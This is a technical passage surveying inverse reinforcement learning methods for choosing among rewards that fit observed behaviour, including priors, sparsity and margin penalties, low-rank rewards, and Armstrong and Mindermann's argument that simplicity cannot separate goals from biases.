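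A uniform prior between −1 and 1 gives no probability to any reward that explains an expert who takes one of two actions more than 88% of the time, because the two actions' rewards would have to differ by more than 2. The limits of the range therefore matter as much as the flatness. State-only rewards explain the two-state expert only if the two states' rewards differ by 2.773, so this prior rules out "Y is good", "X is bad" and every other state-only explanation. It still allows many rewards that depend on the action.

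The total prior weight of each policy matters when the record is short or noisy, or when the expert has never visited some states. With a full record, only the prior's shape within the feasible set matters, as in the previous section, and giving every policy the same total weight does not determine that shape.

### Bounding values instead of rewards

Lazzati and Metelli replace the hypercube with a set that bounds values and advantages. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much the agent loses by taking action a once before returning to its best policy. It is zero for an optimal action and negative or zero for the others. Any reward can be written as

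r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s,a)

so choosing the values and the advantages fixes the reward. For an optimal expert, any values will do, as long as the expert's own actions have zero advantage.

Now fix a deterministic policy π in an environment with n states and k actions. The values and the advantages of the actions not taken fill a box. Turning that box into rewards multiplies its volume by D = abs(det(I − γP)), where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. This factor varies between policies. Lazzati and Metelli compensate by letting each value range between plus and minus C₁D^(−1/n), while each advantage ranges from −C₂ to 0. The n values contribute (2C₁)ⁿ/D to the volume of the box, the factor D cancels, and every deterministic policy ends up with the same volume of rewards:

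(2C₁)ⁿ C₂^(n(k−1))

In the two-state example, D is 0.25 for staying in both states, 0.75 for switching in both, and 0.5 for the other two policies. Rewards that favour staying in both may therefore have values up to 2C₁, compared with 1.15C₁ for rewards that favour switching in both. Each policy now has a probability of exactly one quarter.

Soft-optimal experts need no such correction. Their rewards have the form log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)], and the map from ν to rewards scales volumes by a factor that depends on the dynamics but not on the policy. If each ν(s) ranges between −C₁ and C₁, the set of rewards that fit a policy therefore has the same volume for every policy. The bound C₂ only excludes policies that take some action too rarely. The same argument works for Boltzmann-rational experts.

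In the two-state example, the smallest constants that Lazzati and Metelli give to guarantee that the new set contains the hypercube are C₁ = C₂ = 3. With these constants, the new set has 81 times the volume of the hypercube, although they say it remains close in size. Most of the new prior's weight therefore falls on rewards that the old prior excluded.

The new prior also depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so an observer who studies the same expert in two environments needs two different priors over the same goals. Lazzati and Metelli reply that they use the prior only as a mathematical tool for weighting the candidates, and don't assume the expert's reward came from it. They also prove that the equality can fail in a new environment. In their example, both actions in state 1 originally lead back to state 1, and state 2 is separate. In the new environment, one of those actions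 leads to state 2, which has no exit. With C₁ = 1, C₂ = 2 and a discount factor close to 1, the prior built for the original environment gives staying in state 1 a probability of one third. This probability moves towards one quarter as C₂ increases, whereas the ordinary uniform prior gives exactly one half.

### The average reward

Lazzati and Metelli want a policy for a new environment that minimizes the average loss over the feasible set, rather than the best-case or worst-case loss. As with the posterior mean in the previous section, planning with the average reward is enough. They call this average the centroid, and their prior makes it easy to compute.

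For a soft-optimal expert, each ν(s) is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero and leaves only log π(a|s). For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the advantage is the log of the ratio of the action's probability to the largest action probability in that state, and the values again average to zero. For an optimal expert, the average advantage is −C₂/2 for actions the expert doesn't take and zero for those it does. Rescaling turns these into 0 and 1, respectively.

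| Model of the expert | Average reward, up to rescaling | X,stay | X,switch | Y,stay | Y,switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 otherwise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft-optimal | log of the action's probability | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Boltzmann-rational | log of the action's probability over the largest in that state | −1.39 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |

The first row is for an expert who always switches from X and always stays in Y, and the other two are for the usual expert, who does so 80% of the time. The soft-optimal row gives the reward in the feasible set with ν = 0, labelled "the moves themselves matter" in the first section. The uniform prior between −1 and 1 gives a different average for the same soft-optimal expert: −0.76, 0.49, 0.76 and −0.49.

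These formulas use only the expert's action frequencies, even though the prior was built from the dynamics. For an optimal expert, a record that includes every state the expert visits is enough to compute the average exactly. In unvisited states, each of the k actions gets probability 1/k, because the policies that match the record are equally likely to take any of them.

Lazzati and Metelli also consider unequal weights on the policies. For an optimal expert, correcting the weights changes the average reward only in states the expert did not visit. There, the average reward for an action becomes the share of the matching policies' total weight that belongs to policies taking that action. (The printed theorem has one minus this share, but the proof leads to the version given here.)

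### Replaying the expert's actions

All three averages reward the agent for doing what the expert did in the same state. For a Boltzmann-rational expert who visits every state, the expert's most frequent action in each state has reward 0 and every other action has a lower reward. An agent can therefore maximise its return under any dynamics by always taking the expert's most frequent action. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with this reward in any new environment gives the policy that was best in the original one, and that the same holds for an optimal expert who visits every state.

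Suppose the two actions in the two-state example exchange their effects, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. An agent that plans with the soft-optimal average still chooses "switch" in X and "stay" in Y, so it remains in X if it starts there and moves to X if it starts in Y, whereas the expert spent most of its time in Y. If the true reward is "Y is good", this agent earns nothing starting from X, while the best policy would earn 2.77. If the expert cared about the actions themselves, the agent does the right thing. The uniform prior's average leads to the same actions, so the corrected prior does not cause this failure.

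An agent given the soft-optimal average generally replays the expert's behaviour less exactly. The best available reward is −0.69 in a state where the expert splits its choices evenly between two actions, but −0.01 in a state where it takes one action 99% of the time. In a new environment, an agent may go to the second state merely because the expert was more predictable there. The average leaves out the ν terms, which are harmless shaping only under the original dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine considered this reward in 2017, found that it could fail in new environments, and therefore added assumptions about the reward.

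The simulations in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* use a 10 × 10 grid with four movement actions and one for standing still. The new environment reverses the direction of each movement action and leaves standing still unchanged. One expert walks right for a few steps and stops. Lazzati and Metelli compare the optimal policy for the average reward with a mimic, the policy whose discounted frequencies of states and actions in the new grid come closest to the expert's in the old one.

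The two policies are similar in that both try to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert took them, but they prefer different cells. The mimic favours cells that the expert visited often, while the average reward treats all visited cells alike. When the expert is noisy and the imitator starts outside the visited region, the mimic heads for the most visited part of it, while the agent with the average reward goes to any visited cell. Unvisited cells give a reward of about −14 per step in these runs, the logarithm of the one-in-a-million floor that Lazzati and Metelli put on action probabilities. With an obstacle in the way and a discount factor of 0.9, the mimic goes around it to reach more of the expert's cells, while the agent with the soft-optimal average reward goes to nearer ones. At 0.99, that agent goes around the obstacle too.

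Lazzati and Metelli also tried copying the expert's policy directly, with random actions in unvisited cells, and planning with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set. The copied policy often behaved meaninglessly, and the arbitrary reward gave behaviour with little relation to the expert's. Planning with the average reward clearly imitated the expert better than either method. But the simulations measure resemblance to the expert, not regret under a known reward, so they don't show whether the expert would have wanted an action repeated after its effect had reversed.

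### Can any prior be uninformative?

The principle of indifference recommends equal probabilities for possibilities that nothing distinguishes. For continuous quantities, those probabilities depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a 60 km journey took between one and two hours. The chance that the average speed was above 40 km/h is one half if every duration is equally likely, but two thirds if every speed is equally likely. Rewards, policies and values are related in a similar way, so a distribution that is flat over one is usually not flat over the others. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli call the members of the feasible set "equally-plausible candidates" for the true reward. They fit the behaviour equally well, but calling them equally plausible requires a choice of scale.

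Even the corrected prior is flat over policies only in a limited sense. Equal volumes mean equal probabilities for deterministic policies but not for soft-optimal experts, because slices of equal size can lie closer together in one region than in another. With one state and two actions, the corrected prior is flat over the log-odds. If it allows action probabilities down to one in a million, it gives two thirds of its probability to experts who take one action more than 99% of the time, and only 3% to experts who take each action between 40% and 60% of the time.

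The corrected prior also makes a soft-optimal expert's values independent of its policy. However often the expert goes to Y, the posterior distributions of ν(X) and ν(Y) both stay flat between −C₁ and C₁. Someone who watches a person walk to the same café every morning would normally conclude that the person values being there. This prior rules out that inference, which is a strong assumption for a prior meant to contain no information.

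Equal treatment of policies also does not require ν to average to zero. If the range for each value keeps its width but is centred on ν(X) = 3.219 and ν(Y) = 5.991, every slice has the same size as before, but the average reward for the two-state expert is now "Y is good". Zero is the natural centre only if the observer has no reason to treat the states differently. That assumption is reasonable when the states are just labels, but less so when one is a hospital and the other a cliff edge.

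Harold Jeffreys devised a standard rule for avoiding dependence on scale. It sets the prior density by how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values, and it gives the same prior whichever scale is used. The rule fails when applied to the whole reward, because the data cannot distinguish rewards within a feasible set and the formula therefore gives a density of zero everywhere. An observer can still use it for the expert's action probabilities, but must choose a distribution for ν some other way.

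## Sparsity, margin and rank penalties

Another way to choose among the rewards that fit is to prefer simple ones, such as those with few non-zero entries, or ones under which deviating from the expert's choices loses a lot of reward. An optimiser then searches for the reward that best meets the chosen criteria. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* took this approach in 2000, before Bayesian IRL existed, and presented its criteria as heuristics for removing degeneracy.

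### The linear programme

Ng and Russell's method assumes a perfect expert, a known policy and a reward that depends only on the state. Let r be the list of state rewards, P\* the transition matrix under the expert's actions and Pₐ the matrix under action a. The expert's values are then v = (I − γP\*)⁻¹r. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, state the programme as follows:

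maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P\* − Pₐ)v](s) − λ Σₛ abs(r(s))

subject to (P\* − Pₐ)v ≥ 0 in every state and for every action, and −Rmax ≤ r(s) ≤ Rmax

The minimum runs over the actions the expert did not take. The constraints require the expert's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any alternative would lead to. The margin, which the programme maximises, is the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over states. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and it tends to set individual rewards exactly to zero. The bound Rmax is needed because doubling every reward would otherwise double the objective, leaving it with no maximum.

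The constraints do not exclude any of the degenerate rewards. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them because every action then leads to equally valuable states. Constant rewards have a margin of zero, so when λ is small they score worse than any reward that separates the expert's actions from the rest. But adding a constant to a reward does not change its margin. The L1 penalty determines that constant because, ignoring the bounds, the sum of absolute values is smallest when the median reward is zero. When most states are alike, those states therefore get a reward of zero.

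If λ is too large, the penalty makes the zero reward the solution again. Zhu and colleagues derive the threshold above which this happens and recommend searching for a λ just below it to get the simplest informative reward.

In the two-state example, take the perfect expert who always switches from X and always stays in Y. The gap is r(Y) − r(X) in both states, so the programme maximises

2(r(Y) − r(X)) − λ(abs(r(X)) + abs(r(Y)))

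For any λ below 2, the solution is r(X) = −Rmax and r(Y) = Rmax, and for any λ above 2, both rewards are zero. Zhu and colleagues note that a user who knows the rewards are non-negative can set the lower bound to zero, in which case the programme returns "Y is good". With an upper bound of zero, it would return "X is bad". The choice between these readings therefore depends on the permitted range, not on the margin or the penalty.

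λ has more effect on the solution when rewards can depend on the action. If the margin is the gap in action values, the objective becomes 2r(Y,stay) − r(X,stay) − r(Y,switch), minus the penalty. When λ is below 1, these three entries go to their bounds. When λ is between 1 and 2, only r(Y,stay) is nonzero, so a single reward for staying in Y explains the expert's behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues tested the state-only version on a 16 × 16 grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy matched the expert's in 94% of states. The constraints force the expert's policy to be optimal, so the other 6% should be ties between actions, apart from numerical error. Ties can occur because the programme maximises the sum of the gaps, which can leave some of them at zero.

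Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank*, connect the margin to opportunity cost in economics, the value of the best alternative a person gives up. Maximising the margin amounts to assuming that every choice mattered to the expert as much as the bounds allow, so someone who picks one of two nearly equal routes to work would appear to care strongly about the difference.

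### Requiring a margin in every state

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the trade-off by requiring a gap of at least 1 between the expert's action and every alternative in every state, then minimising the reward's L1 norm. This is a support-vector machine, a standard method for separating points with a plane. Each comparison between two actions is a point, and the reward defines the plane. Zero and constant rewards fail the constraints, and there is no λ to tune.

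In the two-state example, with state-only rewards, the constraint is r(Y) − r(X) ≥ 1. Rewarding only Y, penalising only X and every split between the two achieve the smallest possible norm, 1, so the solver's tie-breaking rule determines which one it returns. With action-dependent rewards, the solution is unique: −2/3 for staying in X, 2/3 for staying in Y and zero for switching.

The method fails when no reward can give the expert's policy a strict advantage. An expert who always switches is an example under state-only rewards, since only r(X) = r(Y) makes that behaviour optimal. Two actions with identical effects, such as standing still and walking into a wall, cause the same trouble if the expert takes one of them. (Komanduru and Honorio also describe a case in which no non-zero reward fits at all. This cannot happen, because a constant reward always fits.)

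Their guarantee covers the case where the dynamics are estimated from samples. Let β be the largest margin that a reward with L1 norm 1 can achieve in every state at once. With n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough to ensure, with high probability, that the observed policy is optimal for the recovered reward under the true dynamics. This can't establish that the recovered reward resembles the expert's, because the observed policy is optimal for every reward in the feasible set.

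Komanduru and Honorio compared the two methods on random problems with five or seven states, where β was about 0.003. Once the sample size reached the theoretical level, their method succeeded in almost every trial, while the linear programme succeeded far less often. This is probably again because the linear programme leaves some gaps at zero, which a small error in the estimated dynamics can turn negative. The experiment had no true reward to recover. A trial counted as a success if the observed policy was optimal under the recovered reward, so an all-zero reward would have scored 100%.

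### The sparse rewards of a noisy expert

For a soft-optimal expert, the margin can't distinguish between rewards in the feasible set, so the choice is left to sparsity. The difference in action value between two actions equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is the same for every feasible reward. Constant rewards are already ruled out, because the expert doesn't choose actions uniformly at random. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this result beyond entropy to a wider family of strongly convex regularisers on the policy.

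In the two-state example, the feasible set has two free numbers, so we can usually set two of the four rewards to zero. There are six such pairs, and each gives a different reward function.

| Reading | X,stay | X,switch | Y,stay | Y,switch | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is worth 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 5.55 |
| X costs 2.77 | −2.77 | −2.77 | 0 | 0 | 5.55 |
| Switching pays in X and costs in Y | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | 5.55 |
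| The favoured action pays 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 2.77 |
| The unfavoured action costs 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| Staying costs in X and pays in Y | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.85 |

Every reward in the feasible set has at least two non-zero entries, so minimising their number leaves a six-way tie. The L1 norm breaks the tie in favour of the last row, which is neither "Y is good" nor "X is bad". Its entries are those of the support-vector solution multiplied by log 4. The L1 norm favours staying because an agent that stays can collect the same reward again at the next step, so a small reward has a large effect on behaviour.

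The L1 norm is usually introduced as a convenient substitute for counting non-zero entries, but here it also favours small totals, and that preference determines which reward is chosen. The result also depends on what we count. If we count states with any non-zero reward instead of state–action pairs, only "Y is worth 2.77" and "X costs 2.77" remain, each with one such state.

Suppose "Y is good" is the true reward and the two actions swap effects, as in the previous section. If we ignore the entropy term, an agent with the L1 reward that starts in X stays there, because leaving now requires the action penalised by 0.92. Sparsity leads to the same failure as averaging over the feasible set.

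### Rewards that change over time

A method that looks for one fixed reward can fail when the expert's goals change. Zhu and colleagues simulate an agent that chases a rewarded cell around a 48 × 48 grid, and the reward moves to a random cell after each capture. The agent's moves contradict one another, and in such cases the linear programme is likely to return zero. They therefore split the record at each jump and solve each piece separately, but they supply the jump times themselves.

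Shehab and colleagues infer the times of the changes as well. Their expert is soft-optimal over a fixed number of steps T, and both reward and policy may differ at each step t. The feasible set has the familiar form

rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

with ν equal to zero after the last step. There is now a free number for every state at every step, so almost any pattern of change could explain the behaviour. Shehab and colleagues choose the reward that changes least often.

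Minimising the number of non-zero entries is usually a hard computational problem, but a greedy algorithm solves this version exactly:

1. Start at the final step and look for the longest interval ending there that one unchanging reward can explain. Each check means solving a system of linear equations, and a bisection search keeps the number of checks small.
2. Record a switch at the start of that interval.
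3. Repeat from there until the intervals reach the first step.

The greedy algorithm finds a solution with the fewest switches because whether one reward can explain an interval depends only on the behaviour inside it. If the values after the interval change, shaping the reward with the same potential at every step offsets the change and keeps the reward constant across the interval. (The printed proof adjusts only the last step's reward, which would break this constancy, but shaping every step fixes the proof.) Each greedy interval reaches back as far as possible, so no other solution can have an earlier last switch, an earlier second-to-last switch, and so on. A solution with fewer switches would have to contain an interval that the algorithm had already found impossible.

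The test used a 5 × 5 grid, five actions and 50 steps. Shehab and colleagues drew a random reward for each state and action, then changed it at five random times by adding random amounts whose maximum rose from 0.1 to 0.4. They ran the algorithm on the exact policy and on policies estimated from trajectories, with ten reward functions for each. The agreement score compares the inferred intervals with the true ones. A perfect match scores 1, and chance agreement scores about 0.

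| Trajectories | Agreement | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 800,000 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 400,000 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

The algorithm needs eight million trajectories for only 25 states because it must tolerate sampling error in every estimated probability, and it can miss real changes that fall within that tolerance. If visits were spread evenly, 200,000 trajectories would give 8,000 visits to each state at each step. The tolerance on the logarithm of a probability of 0.2 would then be about 0.14, more than the largest addition at the smallest switch. The algorithm never found more than five switches, so its errors with too little data make the expert's goals look more stable than they were.

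These figures cover only when the reward changed, not how well the algorithm recovered the reward's values. The true rewards were also designed to have few switches. Shehab and colleagues did not try this algorithm on a reward that drifted a little at every step, which would have violated the assumption.

### Few features without naming them

For drifting rewards they use a different penalty. The reward at every step is modelled as a weighted sum of the same few features, and only the weights change. If the rewards for each step are the columns of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the number of features needed, so the simplest explanation is the member of the feasible set with the lowest rank. Unlike methods with hand-designed features, this one finds the features along with the weights.

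Minimising rank directly is generally intractable, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures the matrix's strength along one independent direction, and the rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The nuclear norm therefore replaces a count with a sum, as the L1 norm does for individual entries. This makes the problem convex.

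In the experiment by Shehab and colleagues, the true reward had two features, one for a home cell and one for a cell with water, with weights that followed a random walk. The method recovered cleaner maps of the two features than dynamic IRL, an earlier method for time-varying rewards, although dynamic IRL received far fewer demonstrations because it does not scale as well. A low-rank matrix determines only the space that its features span, so the researchers aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which helped the maps match.

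The transfer test is more informative. Each method learned a reward from the exact policy in an open grid. The researchers then computed the optimal policy for that reward in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky cells that held the agent in place with probability 0.8. The scores below are log-likelihoods of trajectories from the truly optimal policy in the new grid, so values nearer zero are better.

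| Policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Expert's old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between copying the old policy and acting optimally in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky grid. The other two methods' rewards did worse than copying in three of four comparisons. So an inferred reward can be a worse guide to a new environment than the behaviour it came from, but a suitable penalty can prevent this.

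But the true reward had a rank of exactly two, so the experiment tests the penalty when its assumption is correct. Maximum entropy IRL had the true features but had to assume, wrongly, that their weights never changed. A fairer trial would include a true reward that needed a new feature at every step.

### Imperfect demonstrators

When no demonstrator is optimal, the set of compatible rewards is larger and degenerate rewards are harder to exclude. Kim and colleagues allow each demonstrator to fall short of optimal by a declared amount ε. They require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which excludes the zero reward but admits the constant reward. This constraint also gives every candidate an L1 norm of one, so an L1 penalty would have no effect. They list "degenerate or sparse rewards" as the main problem, because such rewards may fail to separate the demonstrators' behaviour from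 worse behaviour.

Their coverage penalty requires the value of every state–action pair that no demonstrator visited to be at least δ below the best available value. This is much like Komanduru and Honorio's margin, but only for untried actions. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy that spends a fraction p of its discounted time on such pairs must be suboptimal by at least δp − ε, with ε taken from the best demonstrator. No policy is suboptimal under a constant reward, so the penalty excludes constant rewards whenever δp exceeds ε for some policy. If ε exceeds δ, the bound is negative for every policy and guarantees nothing.

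One way to choose among rewards that fit the same behaviour is to maximise the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be much worse. A constant reward gives a difference of zero. For language models, the baseline can be the pretrained model. If nothing better is available, it can be a random policy.

For the perfect expert in the two-state example, with a random baseline and an equal chance of starting in either state, the difference in return is proportional to 2r(Y,stay) − r(X,stay) − r(Y,switch), which is the margin from the linear programme. The method selects a reward that is nonzero only for staying in Y. This is the sparsest reward possible, although the method is meant to avoid uninformative sparse rewards.

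Kim and colleagues tested the baseline method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. But a constant reward would have had a shortfall of zero, so this measure cannot show that the method avoids degenerate rewards.

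In the language-model experiment, five demonstrators each used one arithmetic tool correctly, and the learned model had to score a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake. It did so 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL and 50% for a constant reward.

### When the intended reward is not sparse

Sparsity suits tasks with one goal. If the expert heads for a single cell on a grid of 100, the reward "this cell is good" has one non-zero entry and "every other cell is bad" has 99, so a sparsity penalty favours the first. At least one test in the 2000 paper had a single goal. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, reproduces that test's true reward, in which only one state is rewarded, and shows the estimate becoming simpler as λ rises.

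An L1 penalty can recover the wrong reward when the expert is avoiding side effects. Suppose two corridors without turnings, each five cells long, lead from a fork to the same place. Every cell on the left contains a vase, and the expert loses 1 for each vase it knocks over. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left lowers the expert's return by 3.69, so a soft-optimal expert goes right 97.6% of the time. Its choices identify only this difference in return, not how the loss is divided among the cells. If rewards can depend only on the state, the L1 penalty selects a reward of −4.10 for the first vase's cell and zero for the other four. The first cell is discounted least, so this reward has a norm of 4.10, compared with 5 for the true reward. A reward of +4.10 for the first cell on the right fits the behaviour equally well and has the same norm.

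An agent with that reward would knock over the other four vases if a new route passed them but not the first. A Gaussian prior does somewhat better because it spreads the penalty across all five vases, assigning them penalties of 0.39 to 0.60 and giving the five empty cells matching bonuses. It underestimates the penalty for every vase but still assigns one to each. The same problem arises with fuel, wear and small delays, where many small penalties combine to produce one visible choice.

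Direct tests of sparsity on dense rewards are hard to find, and even comparisons with a flat prior are rare. In Levine and colleagues' grid of coloured objects, a Laplace prior helped maximum entropy IRL, but only two colours affected the reward. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) tried a Dirichlet prior intended to give sparse rewards. It did no better than a uniform prior in preliminary experiments, possibly because it made the optimisation harder. They reported full results only for the uniform prior.

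The vase example also depends on treating each cell as a separate entry. If a feature marked vases, the true reward would have a single non-zero weight and be as sparse as any goal. "A penalty of 1 for every vase" is also a short rule, however many cells it covers, which is a reason to measure a reward's simplicity by the length of its description instead.

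## Description length as a prior, and where it goes wrong

Goals are often much shorter to state than the behaviour that serves them. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, quote an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns but can predict where the drive will end. "Get to the airport" takes four words, whereas a list of turns is long and works from only one starting point. Michaud and colleagues expect the complexity of human goals to grow slowly, if at all, as the behaviour of capable agents becomes much more complicated, though they don't expect those goals to be simple enough to write out by hand.

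An observer could choose among rewards that fit the same behaviour by preferring the one with the shortest description. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. The usual prior gives an object with complexity K a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the probability. No algorithm can compute K for every object, so practical methods have to approximate it.

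### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

The methods in the earlier sections assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, but they leave out systematic mistakes that people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student plans well might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them.

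In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat both the demonstrator's reward and the demonstrator's rationality as unknown. They describe the demonstrator by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1, and the planner p is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the demonstrator's skills, habits and biases. The observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy π and looks for pairs with p(R) = π.

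Every reward fits the observed policy π, because there is a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since a planner can return the observed policy in each of them. Amin and Singh use new environments to remove ambiguity, but this works only because they assume an optimal agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward. To see why, take the reward with the widest gap M between the returns of its best and worst policies. Any policy's return is either at least M/2 below the best or at least M/2 above the worst. In the second case, its regret is at least M/2 under the negated reward, which makes the worst policy the best one. In the two-state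 example, with rewards between −1 and 1, M is 4. The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is.

### Short explanations with the wrong reward

A prior that favours simple explanations usually removes no-free-lunch results like this one, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it fails to here, because some of the shortest explanations contain useless or harmful rewards. The table applies their constructions to the perfect expert in the two-state example, who always switches from X and stays in Y. All five explanations fit this behaviour exactly.

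| Planner | X,stay | X,switch | Y,stay | Y,switch | An agent that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward (intended) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | goes to Y and stays |
| Minimises total reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | goes to X and stays |
| Ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | does anything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | repeats the expert's actions |
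| Takes the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | goes to X and stays |

The last three rows are the degenerate pairs. In the first, the planner contains the whole policy and the reward is empty. In the second, the planner is trivial and the reward contains the whole policy, assigning 1 to each observed action. Lazzati and Metelli's averaging gave the same reward for an optimal expert. The third reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel.

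These pairs are short because a program can build them from the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. It applies that pair's planner to its reward to obtain π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Finding the action with the highest immediate reward, for example, takes only a loop and a comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if these conversions add at most c bits, for some small c. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair.

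The same argument applies to the second row. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair with reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The extra code is two minus signs, so complexity barely distinguishes a person's reward from its opposite.

But a difference of a few bits can matter. With a prior of 2^(−K), ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less probable, so if the intended pair were the shortest, the prior could still favour it strongly. However, the intended pair doesn't always have fewer minus signs. Someone who avoids vases is easy to describe as minimising the number of vases broken. That description pairs a planner that minimises reward with a reward of 1 for each broken vase. An agent that adopted this reward and maximised it would break vases.

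### Is the intended explanation longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is well above the minimum length, because a reasonable pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they imply that the person either never makes a mistake or is equally mistaken at every step.

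People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a division of behaviour into goals and errors contains information about whoever makes it, in addition to the information in the behaviour.

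Critics in online forums have disputed this step because a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. If the most compact program for someone's behaviour works by running their actual planner on their actual goal, the degenerate pairs must include that program and will be slightly longer. A program can also contain information that its output doesn't display and still be shorter than that output. For example, a program that prints a million digits of √2 includes a method for computing √2, but it is far shorter than the digits.

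The critics add that the argument would also count against simplicity in physics. A theory could have empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists still prefer simple theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the 2017 paper, explains why the two cases differ. Two physical theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability for ever, but either can be used for prediction. The choice between two rewards that predict the same behaviour does matter, because maximising one can be the worst possible policy under the other.

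The critics show that the conjecture is unproven, but their alternative also needs support. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might have no part that corresponds to a goal, or several parts that could. In NIPS's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer called an earlier form of the assumption unjustified, then raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. The reviewer thought that the no-free-lunch theorem mostly restated the result by Everitt and colleagues, and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution.

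*Preferences as an instinctive stance* claims that full rationality is a simpler explanation of human behaviour than the one we reach through empathy. On this view, a superintelligent AI that could predict people perfectly might still conclude that they never make mistakes, and no observation would contradict that conclusion.

### Changing the measure of simplicity

An object's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it. Changing languages alters the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could encode the intended pair as "0" and every other pair as an extremely long string. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and choosing one because it gives human goals short descriptions would amount to choosing a prior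 over goals.

Another proposal is to count computation time. The reward function that rewards observed actions seems inefficient, because the planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find the rewarded one. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so with four actions the extra runs add only about two bits. A measure that adds the running time itself penalises them much more, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a way round this. If the planner can read the reward function's source code, it can recognise a program of the form "reward whatever π does" and simply run π. The planner that ignores its reward doesn't need this workaround, since it takes about as long as the policy.

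Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But a simple rule could divide the states into two groups, with one degenerate pair explaining the behaviour in each group.

### Adding normative assumptions

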